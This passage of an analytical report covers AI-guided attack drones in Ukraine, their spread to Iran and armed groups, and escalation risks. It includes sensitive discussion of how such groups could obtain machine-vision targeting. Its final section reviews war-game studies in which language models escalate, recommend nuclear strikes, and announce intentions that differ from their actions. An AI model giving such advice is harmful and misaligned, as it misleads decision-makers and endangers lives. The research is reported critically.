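| Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Apparently not | Jetson, and code listing types of target | Reporters saw two drones; Nvidia identified the module |
| V2Us without modems, late 2025 | Apparently not | Jetson and reported recognition software | None known |
| V2U attack on Velykyi Burluk, May 2025 | Probably, by phone modem | The same parts, and accounts of the flight | None known |
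| Shahed MS001, June 2025 | Probably, by radio modem | Jetson and thermal camera | None known |

There is no public proof that the recognition software controlled the steering in any of the four cases. The evidence is strongest for Zaporizhzhia, because officials say they have read the code.

The MS001 claim is much weaker, because it rests largely on a LinkedIn post by Major General Klochkov that Tom's Hardware reported. Klochkov said the drone ranks targets by value, which requires a step beyond recognizing them, such as an instruction to prefer a radar to a truck. Only the software could show that step, but he published a list of parts. The list includes a radio modem, so the drone fails the test that makes the Molniya case persuasive.

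Klochkov's claim about coordinated groups has the same problem. The Institute for the Study of War notes that a swarm depends on software that lets drones work together and divide targets and tasks, while a modem only carries the messages. Klochkov was also writing to persuade. He ended by saying that Ukraine was fighting "inertia" as well as Russia, which Tom's Hardware read as a call for faster work on Ukraine's own attack drones. The footage from that October of an operator steering a Shahed into a locomotive fits the parts list better than his description of a "digital predator" does. The MS001 may sometimes choose its own targets, but the public evidence supports only the claim that an operator can steer it and a computer can help.

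### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine may have killed people with such a weapon two years earlier. In June 2026 New Scientist reported that ten Ukrainian quadcopters had flown toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and had killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the mission as a one-off. A later article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places it near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and says the drones cut their communications link before they began to search. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

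The evidence is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia because the public account includes no wreckage or code, and a drone developer benefits from a reputation for advanced products. If the account is true, the Ukrainian drones were less restricted than the Molniya, since they could attack anything in an area while the Molniya was limited to one address and a short list of objects.

Mykhailo Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, has since described a second weapon, a drone that chooses its targets without a radio link. He told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that it had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production. Meduza adds that no deaths from these tests have come to light. Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed, said the project was one he might join in the private sector,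 so he too had a reason to praise it.

Fedorov's account is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position. According to the second Small Wars Journal article, Kyiv says it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that full autonomy was still an aspiration in Ukraine and that people were closely involved in decisions to attack. A few tests would not contradict that finding. In the public record, the two countries differ most clearly in scale and choice of targets. Since May, Russia has sent waves of its drones into a city and aimed them at petrol stations, while Ukrainians describe only a few tests.

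### Whether the strike crossed a threshold

Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the strike by late August, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. On 1 July Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital development ministry, presented the antenna-less Molniya in *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) as proof that Russian industry was making drones less vulnerable to electronic warfare. On 4 September Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) repeated, without disputing it, Beskrestnov's statement that Russia was using Molniyas that carried the parameters of particular buildings and vehicles. Neither outlet added evidence, so their reports only weakly support the Ukrainian account.

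Beskrestnov's phrase covers two different weapons: a drone that carries a picture of one recruitment office, which a person chose as the target, and a drone that looks for any vehicle of a given type and chooses which one to attack. At Zaporizhzhia, a person chose the station as a target, while a drone chose the propane tank.

Analysts cited by Semafor say that letting machines interpret the laws of war and decide what is a legitimate target crosses a dangerous threshold. The Red Cross and rights groups oppose AI weapons without a person in the loop on similar grounds, and Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) tied the case to treaty talks in Geneva in November. According to the Small Wars Journal article on the Ukrainian test, a drone without a link leaves no operator's log or video feed, so investigators struggle to establish whether an attack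 was lawful and who was responsible. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, treats crossing the threshold as a Russian achievement. He argues that Russia did so by investing in narrow uses of machine learning while lagging in large models, though he says only that this "may be" its first such case.

However, homing weapons have selected their own targets for decades. Acoustic torpedoes have steered toward the sound of ships' propellers since the Second World War, and one fired at a convoy could hit whichever ship it detected most strongly. Israel's Harpy drone dives on radars that nobody has individually selected. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute similarly described the Zaporizhzhia drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". On this view, the Molniya differs from older homing weapons only in finding targets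 by image rather than by sound or radio signal.

The comparison is right about delegation. At Zaporizhzhia, too, a person decided the main legal question, whether a petrol station was a lawful target, and left little legal judgment to the machine. But the older weapons mostly worked where few civilians were likely to be, or homed in on something that only a military target was likely to emit, whereas a propane tank looks the same at a barracks and at a petrol station. Some experts told Kramer that weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. The Zaporizhzhia drone does not support their argument, because Ukrainian officials have described nothing in its code that would have made it avoid people.

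The Molniya is also much easier to adapt to new types of target. Engineers would have to replace the Harpy's seeker to make it attack something other than a radar, whereas the Molniya's developers need a few thousand pictures of the new target.

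## To 2026: How the drones and their guidance spread to others

Another army or an armed group could adapt the Molniya's software just as easily, but there is no public sign that Russia has given it to anyone. Iran and Russia have so far shared airframes, parts, machine tools and training. Nearly all the drones fly to stored coordinates or follow a pilot's commands.

### Whom Iran has supplied

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran helped to found, was the first known insurgent group to set up a drone programme, according to Paterson and Khalil's *The ungoverned sky* (2026). It flew a drone over northern Israel as early as 2004. New Lines Institute's *As Drones Proliferate, Authoritarian Regimes Profit* reports that Iran gave Hezbollah technology from its Mohajer drone and gave the Houthis technology from its Ababil drone. Hamas, the Palestinian movement in Gaza, first used Iranian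 drone technology in 2021. In June of that year, Iraqi militias paraded aircraft resembling the Ababil-3, and the American commander in the region warned that such groups were turning from rockets to drones. Recorded Future reports that Department 8000 of the Quds Force, the IRGC's foreign operations arm, provides drones and training to the Houthis and to Iraqi and Syrian militias.

Recorded Future also says that Ethiopia, Sudan, Venezuela, Tajikistan, Belarus and Syria received Iranian drones or built them with Iranian help. It cites reports of Mohajer-6 drones in Ethiopia, Iranian drones in Sudan's army, local assembly in Venezuela and a drone factory in Tajikistan.

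| Recipient | What Iran supplied | First public evidence | Time to effective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | Finished drones, technology | 2004 | About 20 years to a strike that killed several soldiers |
| Houthis | Finished drones, later kits | October 2016 | Months against nearby targets, several years at long range |
| Iraqi militias | Drones or close copies, training | By 2021 | Start date unknown; attacks on US forces by 2021 |
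| Ethiopia | Finished drones | August 2021 | No public measure |
| Sudan | Finished drones | By February 2024 | No public measure |
| Venezuela, Tajikistan | Assembly, a factory | By 2022 | No combat use reported |

Hezbollah relied on rockets and missiles to deter Israel, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) suggests that this discouraged its commanders from investing in small drones. The drones' difficulty had little to do with the group's long delay in adopting them. The deadly strike in the table took place on 13 October 2024, when a one-way attack drone killed four soldiers in the dining hall of an Israeli base, according to The Insider's *An unmanned army*.

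### Kits and factories in Yemen

The Houthis' progress is the easiest to follow because their opponents keep capturing their equipment. Conflict Armament Research's *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017) describes seven drones its investigators examined in October 2016 and February 2017. Emirati troops had reportedly intercepted six of them in central Yemen, after smugglers allegedly brought them overland from Oman. Houthi forces were already crashing such drones into the Saudi-led coalition's missile defences. In February 2017 the Houthis displayed four drones as their own designs. One was the Qasef-1, which could fly about 200 km, and Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* found it virtually identical to Iran's Ababil-T.

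The Houthis later adopted two longer-range drones under the name Waid. *Iran Enabling Houthi Attacks Across the Middle East* compares them part by part with the Shahed-131 and Shahed-136. XCEPT, a British-funded research programme on conflict, now credits the group with strikes up to 2,600 km away, thirteen times the range of the Qasef-1.

XCEPT finds that the Houthis make many of these systems inside Yemen from smuggled and imported parts. Conflict Armament Research stresses the Houthis' dependence on Iran. It documented more than 800 missile and drone components from shipments that anti-Houthi forces seized. *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) reports that the weapons came in pieces, with coded labels identifying the system each belonged to, and that the missile names were Iranian. But only 5 percent of the components came from Iran, and the rest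 came from 16 other countries and territories. The two organizations' findings are compatible because seized cargo shows what the Houthis import but gives little evidence of what they make at home.

More recent cargoes suggest local drone production. Abu Bakr (2025), in *Yemen forces seize Chinese drone factory equipment bound for Houthis*, reports that Yemeni government forces found five falsely declared containers of Chinese-made equipment on 2 August 2025. Analysts thought the equipment would have given the Houthis their first semi-industrial line for attack drones. DroneXL's *Yemen seizes drone factory equipment for Houthis* (2025) describes another cargo that October, with machine tools and raw materials.

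It is hard to say how much gets through. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) attributes the rise in detections partly to air strikes on the Houthi-held port of Hudaydah, which diverted ships to government-held Aden. The panel also wrote the report without an arms expert, because the UN had not yet appointed one.

### Why suppliers share, and why they hold back

Money largely explains Iran's dealings with governments. Russia agreed to pay $1.75 billion for drone production, and an analyst told Defense News in 2024 that Iran was offering poorer countries battle-tested weapons at half the usual price. Money explains much less about Iran's support for armed groups such as the Houthis, which gives it a way to hit its enemies without openly taking part. When the Houthis claimed the 2019 attack on Abqaiq, Saudi Arabia and the United States had to argue about who was responsible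 before deciding how to respond.

Combat also tests the weapons. Kasapoglu argues that the Houthis' attacks on American warships gave China useful data on how the US Navy detects and intercepts missiles. He infers this from China's interests and cites no Chinese document, but Russia's rapid changes to the Geran show how much a manufacturer can learn from losses in combat.

The supplier also loses control of the weapons. According to Marine Corps University, the Houthis waited a month before they joined Iran's war in 2026. They can also pass drones on to others. South24 Center, summarising the UN panel's report, says Somali forces seized drones and explosives on their way from Yemen to Somalia, where the Houthis cooperate with al-Shabaab, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda. Sending kits instead of whole factories would let Iran keep some hold over its clients, and it also makes smuggling easier.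 Nobody outside Iran can say which reason matters more.

Long War Journal's *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel* (2026) lists Russia's reasons to help Iran: a longer war that raises oil prices and may divert American air-defence missiles from Ukraine, and revenge for American support for Kyiv. But Russia also wants to avoid angering Trump, so the Kremlin has toned down its criticism of the war. Russia needs drones for itself too, since it fell short of its 2025 production target.

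### Russian drones for Iran

On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing Western intelligence, that Russia had nearly completed a shipment of drones to Iran (Judah, Foy and colleagues, *Russia Sending Drones to Iran, Western Intelligence Says*, 2026). The two governments reportedly began discussing the shipment shortly after the war started. The intelligence did not identify the type of drone, although the Geran-2 seemed likely. Antonio Giustozzi of RUSI, who said he had heard of the talks from sources inside the IRGC, thought Iran wanted more advanced drones rather than a larger number (Judah, Foy and colleagues, 2026).

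The claim that Iran fired Geran-2s at the United Arab Emirates is weaker. *Russian-marked Geran-2 drones join Iranian attack on Dubai*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, relies on markings on the wreckage. Kyiv Post, also Ukrainian, relayed similar reports but said it had not been able to verify them. The Emirati defence ministry displayed wreckage on 3 March and identified Shahed types, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Markings prove little, because Russia put the name Geran-2 on Iranian-made drones in 2022. Better evidence would be the foam core, Russian circuit boards or Russian warhead that distinguish the later Gerans.

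Stronger evidence suggests that Iran or its allies received Russian parts. On 2 March a Shahed hit the British air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus. Cyprus Mail's *Drone which hit Cyprus contained Russian technology* (2026), citing The Times, reports that it carried a Russian Kometa-B, an anti-jamming navigation unit that Ukraine had first seen in Russian drones in December. GB News' *Russian technology discovered inside drone that targeted RAF base* attributes the finding to British military investigators and says that Hezbollah is believed to have launched the drone from Lebanon. If the drone did carry the unit and Hezbollah did launch it, a Russian improvement reached an armed group within about three months. The unit protects satellite navigation and does not recognise targets, so its presence is not evidence that AI has spread.

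### Whether machine vision has reached armed groups

There appears to be no clear public record of a machine-vision attack drone being recovered from an armed group. Reports in 2021 said a Turkish Kargu drone had used AI to hunt fighters in Libya, but did not establish whether an operator had chosen the targets, and the drone came from a NATO member. A boat that anti-Houthi forces seized on 30 June 2026 carried servers and chips for operating drones, according to South24 Center (2026). The statement did not mention recognition software, and workshops use servers for many things.

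Hezbollah is the most likely candidate, but it relies on human pilots. It tried small piloted drones in June 2024 and began using them on a large scale in March 2026. Most now trail a fibre-optic cable. According to the Institute for the Study of War, one drone finds a target, a commander approves the strike and a pilot flies a second drone into it. Hezbollah sometimes sends three or more in quick succession, but each has its own operator. It had only about 90 operators in southern Lebanon, though the institute estimates that a new one needs three to five weeks of drone training.

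The Insider counted 214 attacks with these small drones inside Lebanon from March to July 2026 and none in October and November 2024. Hezbollah's attacks on Israeli territory with ordinary one-way attack drones rose from 176 in the earlier period to 343 in the later one, but the later period was more than twice as long, so these attacks were no more frequent. The growth was near the front, where pilots could reach Israeli soldiers with cable-guided drones.

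Russia and Ukraine adopted terminal guidance mainly because of jamming, which doesn't affect drones controlled by cable. Hezbollah's lack of AI is therefore weak evidence about its abilities, though it might want machine vision to hit targets beyond the cable's length or to make better use of its few pilots.

Simple machine vision is already on sale. Sana'Center's *New Technologies in Houthi Drones* lists DJI Mavic 3 quadcopters among the goods that anti-Houthi forces seized in February 2025. These Chinese drones can keep a person or car in view once the user marks it, although DJI designed the feature for filming from a distance, not for diving at a target. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The article cites a CSIS study that found such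 guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine.

The Insider puts the starting price of Hezbollah's drones at up to $400. At that price, eight attempts would cost $3,200, while two attempts with a $100 module on each drone would cost $1,000. The saving would be smaller for Hezbollah than for Ukraine because Hezbollah's cables already prevent many of the same failures as the module.

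### Chinese images for the Houthis

Armed groups may also have had help finding targets from satellites, and possibly from AI. In April 2025 the US State Department said that Chang Guang, the Chinese satellite company it later accused of helping Iran, was supporting Houthi attacks on shipping near Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. According to Kasapoglu, the company allegedly supplied images for use against American warships and merchant vessels, and continued after Washington raised the matter with Beijing.

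The accusation came from a government that was fighting the Houthis, and there are no public logs like the ones the Financial Times checked for Iran's satellite. The accusation also did not depend on AI. It is not known whether Chang Guang used recognition software on the images or its analysts marked ships by hand.

Satellite images are also less useful against ships than against parked aircraft. Even if Chang Guang's fleet took a new image every 37 minutes, a ship sailing at 15 knots would cover 17 km between images. Most merchant ships broadcast their position by radio, so images would help most in finding warships, which often switch their transmitters off. The Houthis would still need radar, a drone or a seeker in the missile to track a warship. They had already hit a ship with a ballistic missile in February 2024, more than a year before the accusation.

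### Two routes to a guided drone

An armed group can get a drone with machine vision from a state or build one from goods on the open market.

| | Supply by a state | Purchase on the open market |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the difficult work | The supplier's engineers | The group's own workshop |
| Controls that apply | UN arms embargoes, sanctions on suppliers, interception at sea | Export licences, customs checks, distributors' checks on buyers, criminal law |
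| Where they fail | Russia and China reject the renewed UN measures on Iran; kits travel as parts | Most parts are ordinary; anyone can download the software |
| What can stop supply | A political decision or the loss of a smuggling route | Arrests and seizures, until the group finds another seller |

Drones supplied by a state are more capable than locally assembled ones, but they depend on a supply route. Hezbollah lost its main route in December 2024, when Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell. It then concentrated on drones it could assemble from commercial parts in workshops in Lebanon. *Hezbollah Uses First Person View Drones Against Israel*, a paper from Israel's Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, relays a claim that the Lebanese army seized a shipment of 5,000 drones in 2025.

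Police can disrupt such purchases. In July 2024 they arrested three people in Spain and one in Germany on suspicion of supplying Hezbollah with drone parts, and the Spanish companies involved had bought more than 200 electric motors, according to ABC News' *The threat Israel didn't foresee*. Parts bought on the open market can also be cheap. The Sana'a Center puts the small jet engines in the February 2025 cargo at $7,890 each, against $69,500 for the engine in the Houthis' cruise missiles.

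The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporters since 1987, is aimed mainly at missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. A Shahed's warhead weighs about 50 kg, and Iran is not a member. Stopping Iran's exports would not end the trade either. Ball assesses in *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan* that the Rapid Support Forces, who are fighting Sudan's army, have made extensive use of attack drones from the United Arab Emirates, which is under no comparable sanctions. Sudan's army has Iranian attack drones.

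### Data and engineers

Armed groups have fewer engineers than states and much less footage to train software on. According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026), developers used more than 10,000 videos to train the guidance of one Ukrainian interceptor drone. Alma, an Israeli research centre cited by The Insider, counted 637 Hezbollah attacks involving drones between 16 April and 21 June 2026, or almost ten a day. At that rate, filming 10,000 attacks would take nearly three years. Groups elsewhere have less experience than Hezbollah. Al Jazeera's *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* (2026) describes fighters in the Sahel linked to ISIL and al-Qaeda who use drones to scout and to attack army positions with explosives.

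Published software removes much of this obstacle. A simple tracker needs no training data, and a developer who trains a free model such as YOLO to recognise a military vehicle needs far fewer pictures than one who builds a model from scratch. If each of Hezbollah's 637 attacks produced ten seconds of useful video at 30 images a second, the group would have about 190,000 images, though most would be nearly identical. The Molniya's garage origins suggest that the work does not require a large institute either.

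The Ukrainian interceptor also has a harder task than Hezbollah's drones, since it must hit a fast aircraft in flight, while they attack soldiers and vehicles on the ground. Hezbollah could probably field a system that locks on to a target chosen by a pilot and finishes the attack. A drone that searches for targets on its own is harder to develop, unless its developers do not care what it hits.

Like North Korea, armed groups would still lack the experience Russian developers gained by losing thousands of drones. A supplier could make up for much of that by including tested flight software with the drone, and customs officers would be unlikely to notice the software.

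## 2022 to 2026: The risk that these weapons widen a war

As more forces acquire attack drones, more drones will hit people and places outside the war they were launched in. Most governments already worry about this. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee for a resolution that lists miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and a new arms race among the dangers of autonomous weapons, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), a page from Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups. Recent incidents are better evidence of the risk than the resolution, and in most of them leaders held back from escalating.

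### Drones that stray

When a drone crosses a border, the country it enters has to guess whether the crossing was deliberate. If that country has allies who have promised to defend it, a navigation error can draw them into the war.

Russian drones entered the airspace of Poland, a NATO member, on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine with about 415 drones and 40 missiles. The Polish government first counted 19 drones and later 21. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down up to four, the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had destroyed Russian drones over allied territory. Poland closed four airports and called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which members can invoke when they feel threatened. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the country was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War.

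Most of the drones that entered Poland were Gerberas, cheap foam decoys, and Polish prosecutors reported no explosives in the wreckage. The worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki, seems to have been caused by the air defence. The newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a missile fired by an F-16 had hit the house after the missile's guidance failed.

Tusk insisted that Russia had sent the drones on purpose. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had pushed the drones off course. About one in twenty of the drones launched that night entered Poland, far more than the one or two that had strayed on earlier nights. It is almost impossible that so many strayed independently, but a jammer affects every drone in its area and could have sent a whole group over the border. The number therefore makes intent more likely but does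 not prove it.

NATO reinforced its eastern patrols two days later, before the question was settled, and did not attack Russia. It had been similarly cautious in November 2022, when a missile killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports called the missile Russian, but within about a day, soon enough to avoid a serious mistake, the Polish president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile.

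Nobody has shown that the drones over Poland carried recognition software. Machine vision could make drones less likely to stray by keeping them on course despite jamming. But if a drone without a radio link, like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, heads for a border, its operators cannot recall it. Such a drone could also misidentify a neutral country's vehicle as a target. No public case of that kind has yet caused a crisis between states.

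### Cheap mass and the pressure to strike first

Russia launched about 242 long-range drones a day in May 2026. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, so firing one at each drone would have used up that year's output in under three days. Defenders therefore save such missiles for harder targets and rely on guns, jamming and cheaper interceptors against drones.

When those run short too, a defender can still destroy the launchers, depots and factories, which takes the war into the attacker's territory. An attacker who expects this has a reason to launch early, before losing the weapons, and the defender knows it. The American economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Each side may strike because it thinks the other is about to.

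The evidence supports only part of this argument. Ukraine has bombed the Russian factory at Izhevsk, more than 1,000 km from the front. Israel hunted Iranian missile launchers during the twelve-day war of June 2025, which also reduced the number of missiles it had to intercept. But both countries were already at war, and there is no clear case of a state at peace attacking because cheap drones threatened to exhaust its defences.

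Korea is the most likely place for these weapons to first widen a war. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for hitting North Korean launchers when an attack appears imminent. Truck-mounted attack drones would give South Korean planners many more vehicles to watch, and a truck leaving its shelter for an exercise looks much like one leaving for war.

Two things weaken the pressure to widen a war. Ukraine now brings down many drones with interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars each, far less than a Geran-2, so defense no longer has to cost more than attack. Long-range drones are also slow. Seoul is about 50 km from the border, and a drone flying at 180 km/h needs nearly 17 minutes to get there, so it is poorly suited to a disarming surprise attack unless launched from close by.

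### Attacks that are hard to attribute

In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop leaflets, and Seoul refused to confirm or deny it. A year later South Korean prosecutors charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, with ordering such flights to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. When Pyongyang complained of more drones in January 2026, the South's military denied sending them, and investigators traced the flights to civilians. North Korean officers could hardly have told from the wreckage whether a president or a civilian had ordered the flights.

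The same uncertainty surrounds older weapons. In September 2026 a mine seriously wounded several South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarised Zone. South Korea said the mine was North Korean and North Korea denied it, according to AsiaOne. The dispute was still raising tension when Kim Jong Un opened his drone exhibition in late October.

A drone that flies without a radio link is a little harder to attribute, because nobody can trace a signal to its operator. The wreckage may also point to several possible culprits, as it did after the strike on the British base in Cyprus.

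So far, doubt about who was responsible has mostly restrained the victims. Washington blamed Iran for the 2019 attack on Abqaiq but did not bomb Iran. Denmark closed Copenhagen Airport for nearly four hours on 22 September 2025 after reports of large drones. Its prime minister said she could not rule out Russian involvement, Moscow denied it, and Denmark did not retaliate. The risk is that attackers see deniable attacks as safe and launch more of them, until one kills so many people that a government retaliates on weak evidence.

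### Decisions faster than leaders can check

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected them to retaliate. A few hours later an IRGC air-defence crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had failed to realign its radar after moving, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. The crew could not reach its command post and fired without permission. The IRGC's aerospace commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

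The crew used no AI, and better software might have saved the airliner by comparing its track with the flight schedule. But software can also mislead a hurried crew. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew trusted this classification and fired, killing both airmen.

The planning software that Russian officers want could spread this problem from missile crews to headquarters. If both sides adopt such software, each has less time to notice that the other is holding back. An order to stop may also arrive after the next strike has been launched.

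Political decisions can still be slow when weapons fire quickly. Tehran and Washington both de-escalated in the week of the airliner disaster. For more than four years, drone crews in Ukraine have made choices in seconds, while governments have taken weeks or months to decide on steps that could widen the war, such as supplying longer-range missiles.

### Nuclear forces

North Korea adopted a law on 8 September 2022 that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces. It also provides that if a hostile attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance.

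"Automatically" probably means that officers would have orders to fire if an attack killed the leadership or cut it off, not that a machine would launch the missiles. North Korean media have described exercises of a "nuclear trigger" management system since March 2023, but there is no public evidence of sensors or software that could launch a missile without people, or of any AI in the system.

Prior orders carry a danger of their own. A missile crew that loses contact because of jamming or a power cut has to decide whether Kim is dead. It may have little time. Ignoring air resistance and the engine's burn, a ballistic missile fired at the most efficient angle over a distance R takes √(2R/g) to arrive, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Seoul is about 195 km from Pyongyang, which gives

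√(2 × 195,000 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 199 seconds, or a little over three minutes.

South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack. The strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the 2026 war must have given Kim more reason to keep the clause.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, out of a similar fear. It entered service in 1985. Former Soviet officers described it to the journalist David Hoffman, who published their accounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors monitored for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether the General Staff was still in contact. If the sensors detected explosions and contact was lost, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would broadcast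 firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, the nuclear retaliation system also known as the Dead Hand, argued that it made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation did not have to fire on an uncertain warning. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Trump, who responded by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

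There is very little evidence that Russia has added AI to its nuclear command systems. The U.S. Army's paper on cooperation among American adversaries briefly mentions that AI tools are being explored for nuclear command, in a sentence that also covers disinformation. The three reports cited there are all about disinformation, so the nuclear claim has no visible support. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), Russia is one of seven nuclear-armed states that have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The other two, North Korea and Israel, have not.

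Recognition software is badly suited to warning of nuclear attack, because nobody has recordings of a real one to train it on. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. That expectation came from outside the warning data, and a classifier trained on simulated attacks would lack it unless its designers had thought of the case.

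Conventional drones could also attack nuclear forces. In November 2024 Putin approved a nuclear doctrine that lists a massed launch of aircraft, missiles and drones across Russia's border among the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks deep inside Russia to attack airfields that hold long-range bombers, part of Russia's nuclear force. Ukraine's security service said that software took over some drones when they lost their signal. Russia answered with large conventional attacks. Ukraine has since sent many large waves of drones across the border without a nuclear response, so that condition in the doctrine looks more like a warning to NATO than a rule that Russia follows.

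### What language models do in war games

Researchers have tested how language models behave as crisis advisers or leaders, and the studies have grown larger and more careful since 2024.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time run eight invented countries through 14 simulated days. Each day, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27 that ranged from talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at times, often suddenly, and a few simulations ended in nuclear use. One reason a version of GPT-4 without safety training gave for using nuclear weapons was "We have it! Let's use it." Most of these models are from 2023 and long out of date.

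Later in 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario changed the models' advice. In 2025 researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Alibaba's Qwen2 was among the three most inclined to recommend escalation, and the models often recommended that Russia and China use less force than the United States and Britain.

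Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

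The models could surrender, but none ever accommodated its rival or withdrew. At most, they reduced the violence. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Deadlines also changed how the models played. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75 percent of those with one. Payne describes it as a passive player that became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was losing and time was running out.

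Jensen and colleagues ran the largest test. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team filled in real countries and extra framing sentences to make 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, with the options in random order:

9,514 × 8 × 5 = 380,560 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its answers. GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did so most often, in 23 percent, though nearly all of those answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

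The models were also inconsistent. Their five answers to the same escalation question all agreed for only 43 percent of the questions, and for a third of the questions no answer came up more than three times. An officer who asks once and gets a firm recommendation might have received a different one by asking again.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The scenarios were otherwise identical, so the country's name caused the difference, probably because of what the training texts contain about North Korea. This matters at least as much for the North's opponents as for the North. If a South Korean or American staff used a model to play Kim, the simulated Kim would choose nuclear weapons more readily than other simulated leaders, which could make striking first look wiser than it is.

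Language has a similar effect. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Tests in English may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when Russian or Iranian staff use it in their own language.

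These games differ from how a real headquarters works. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, and played only when the choice was presented as a move in an academic game. In Payne's tournament 86 percent of the games ended in a knockout, so the setting rewarded winning, and the players had no family or country at risk. A real staff would more likely ask a model to summarise reports or draft three plans than to choose whether to fire.

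The multiple-choice format resembles one real task, in which planners give leaders several courses of action to compare. A model could influence that decision by leaving out an option or describing one as hopeless, even if a general makes the choice. The studies are good evidence that untested models make unreliable advisers but weak evidence that a model would start a war, particularly since Russia's forces are not known to have formally adopted one.

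### Reasons the danger may be smaller

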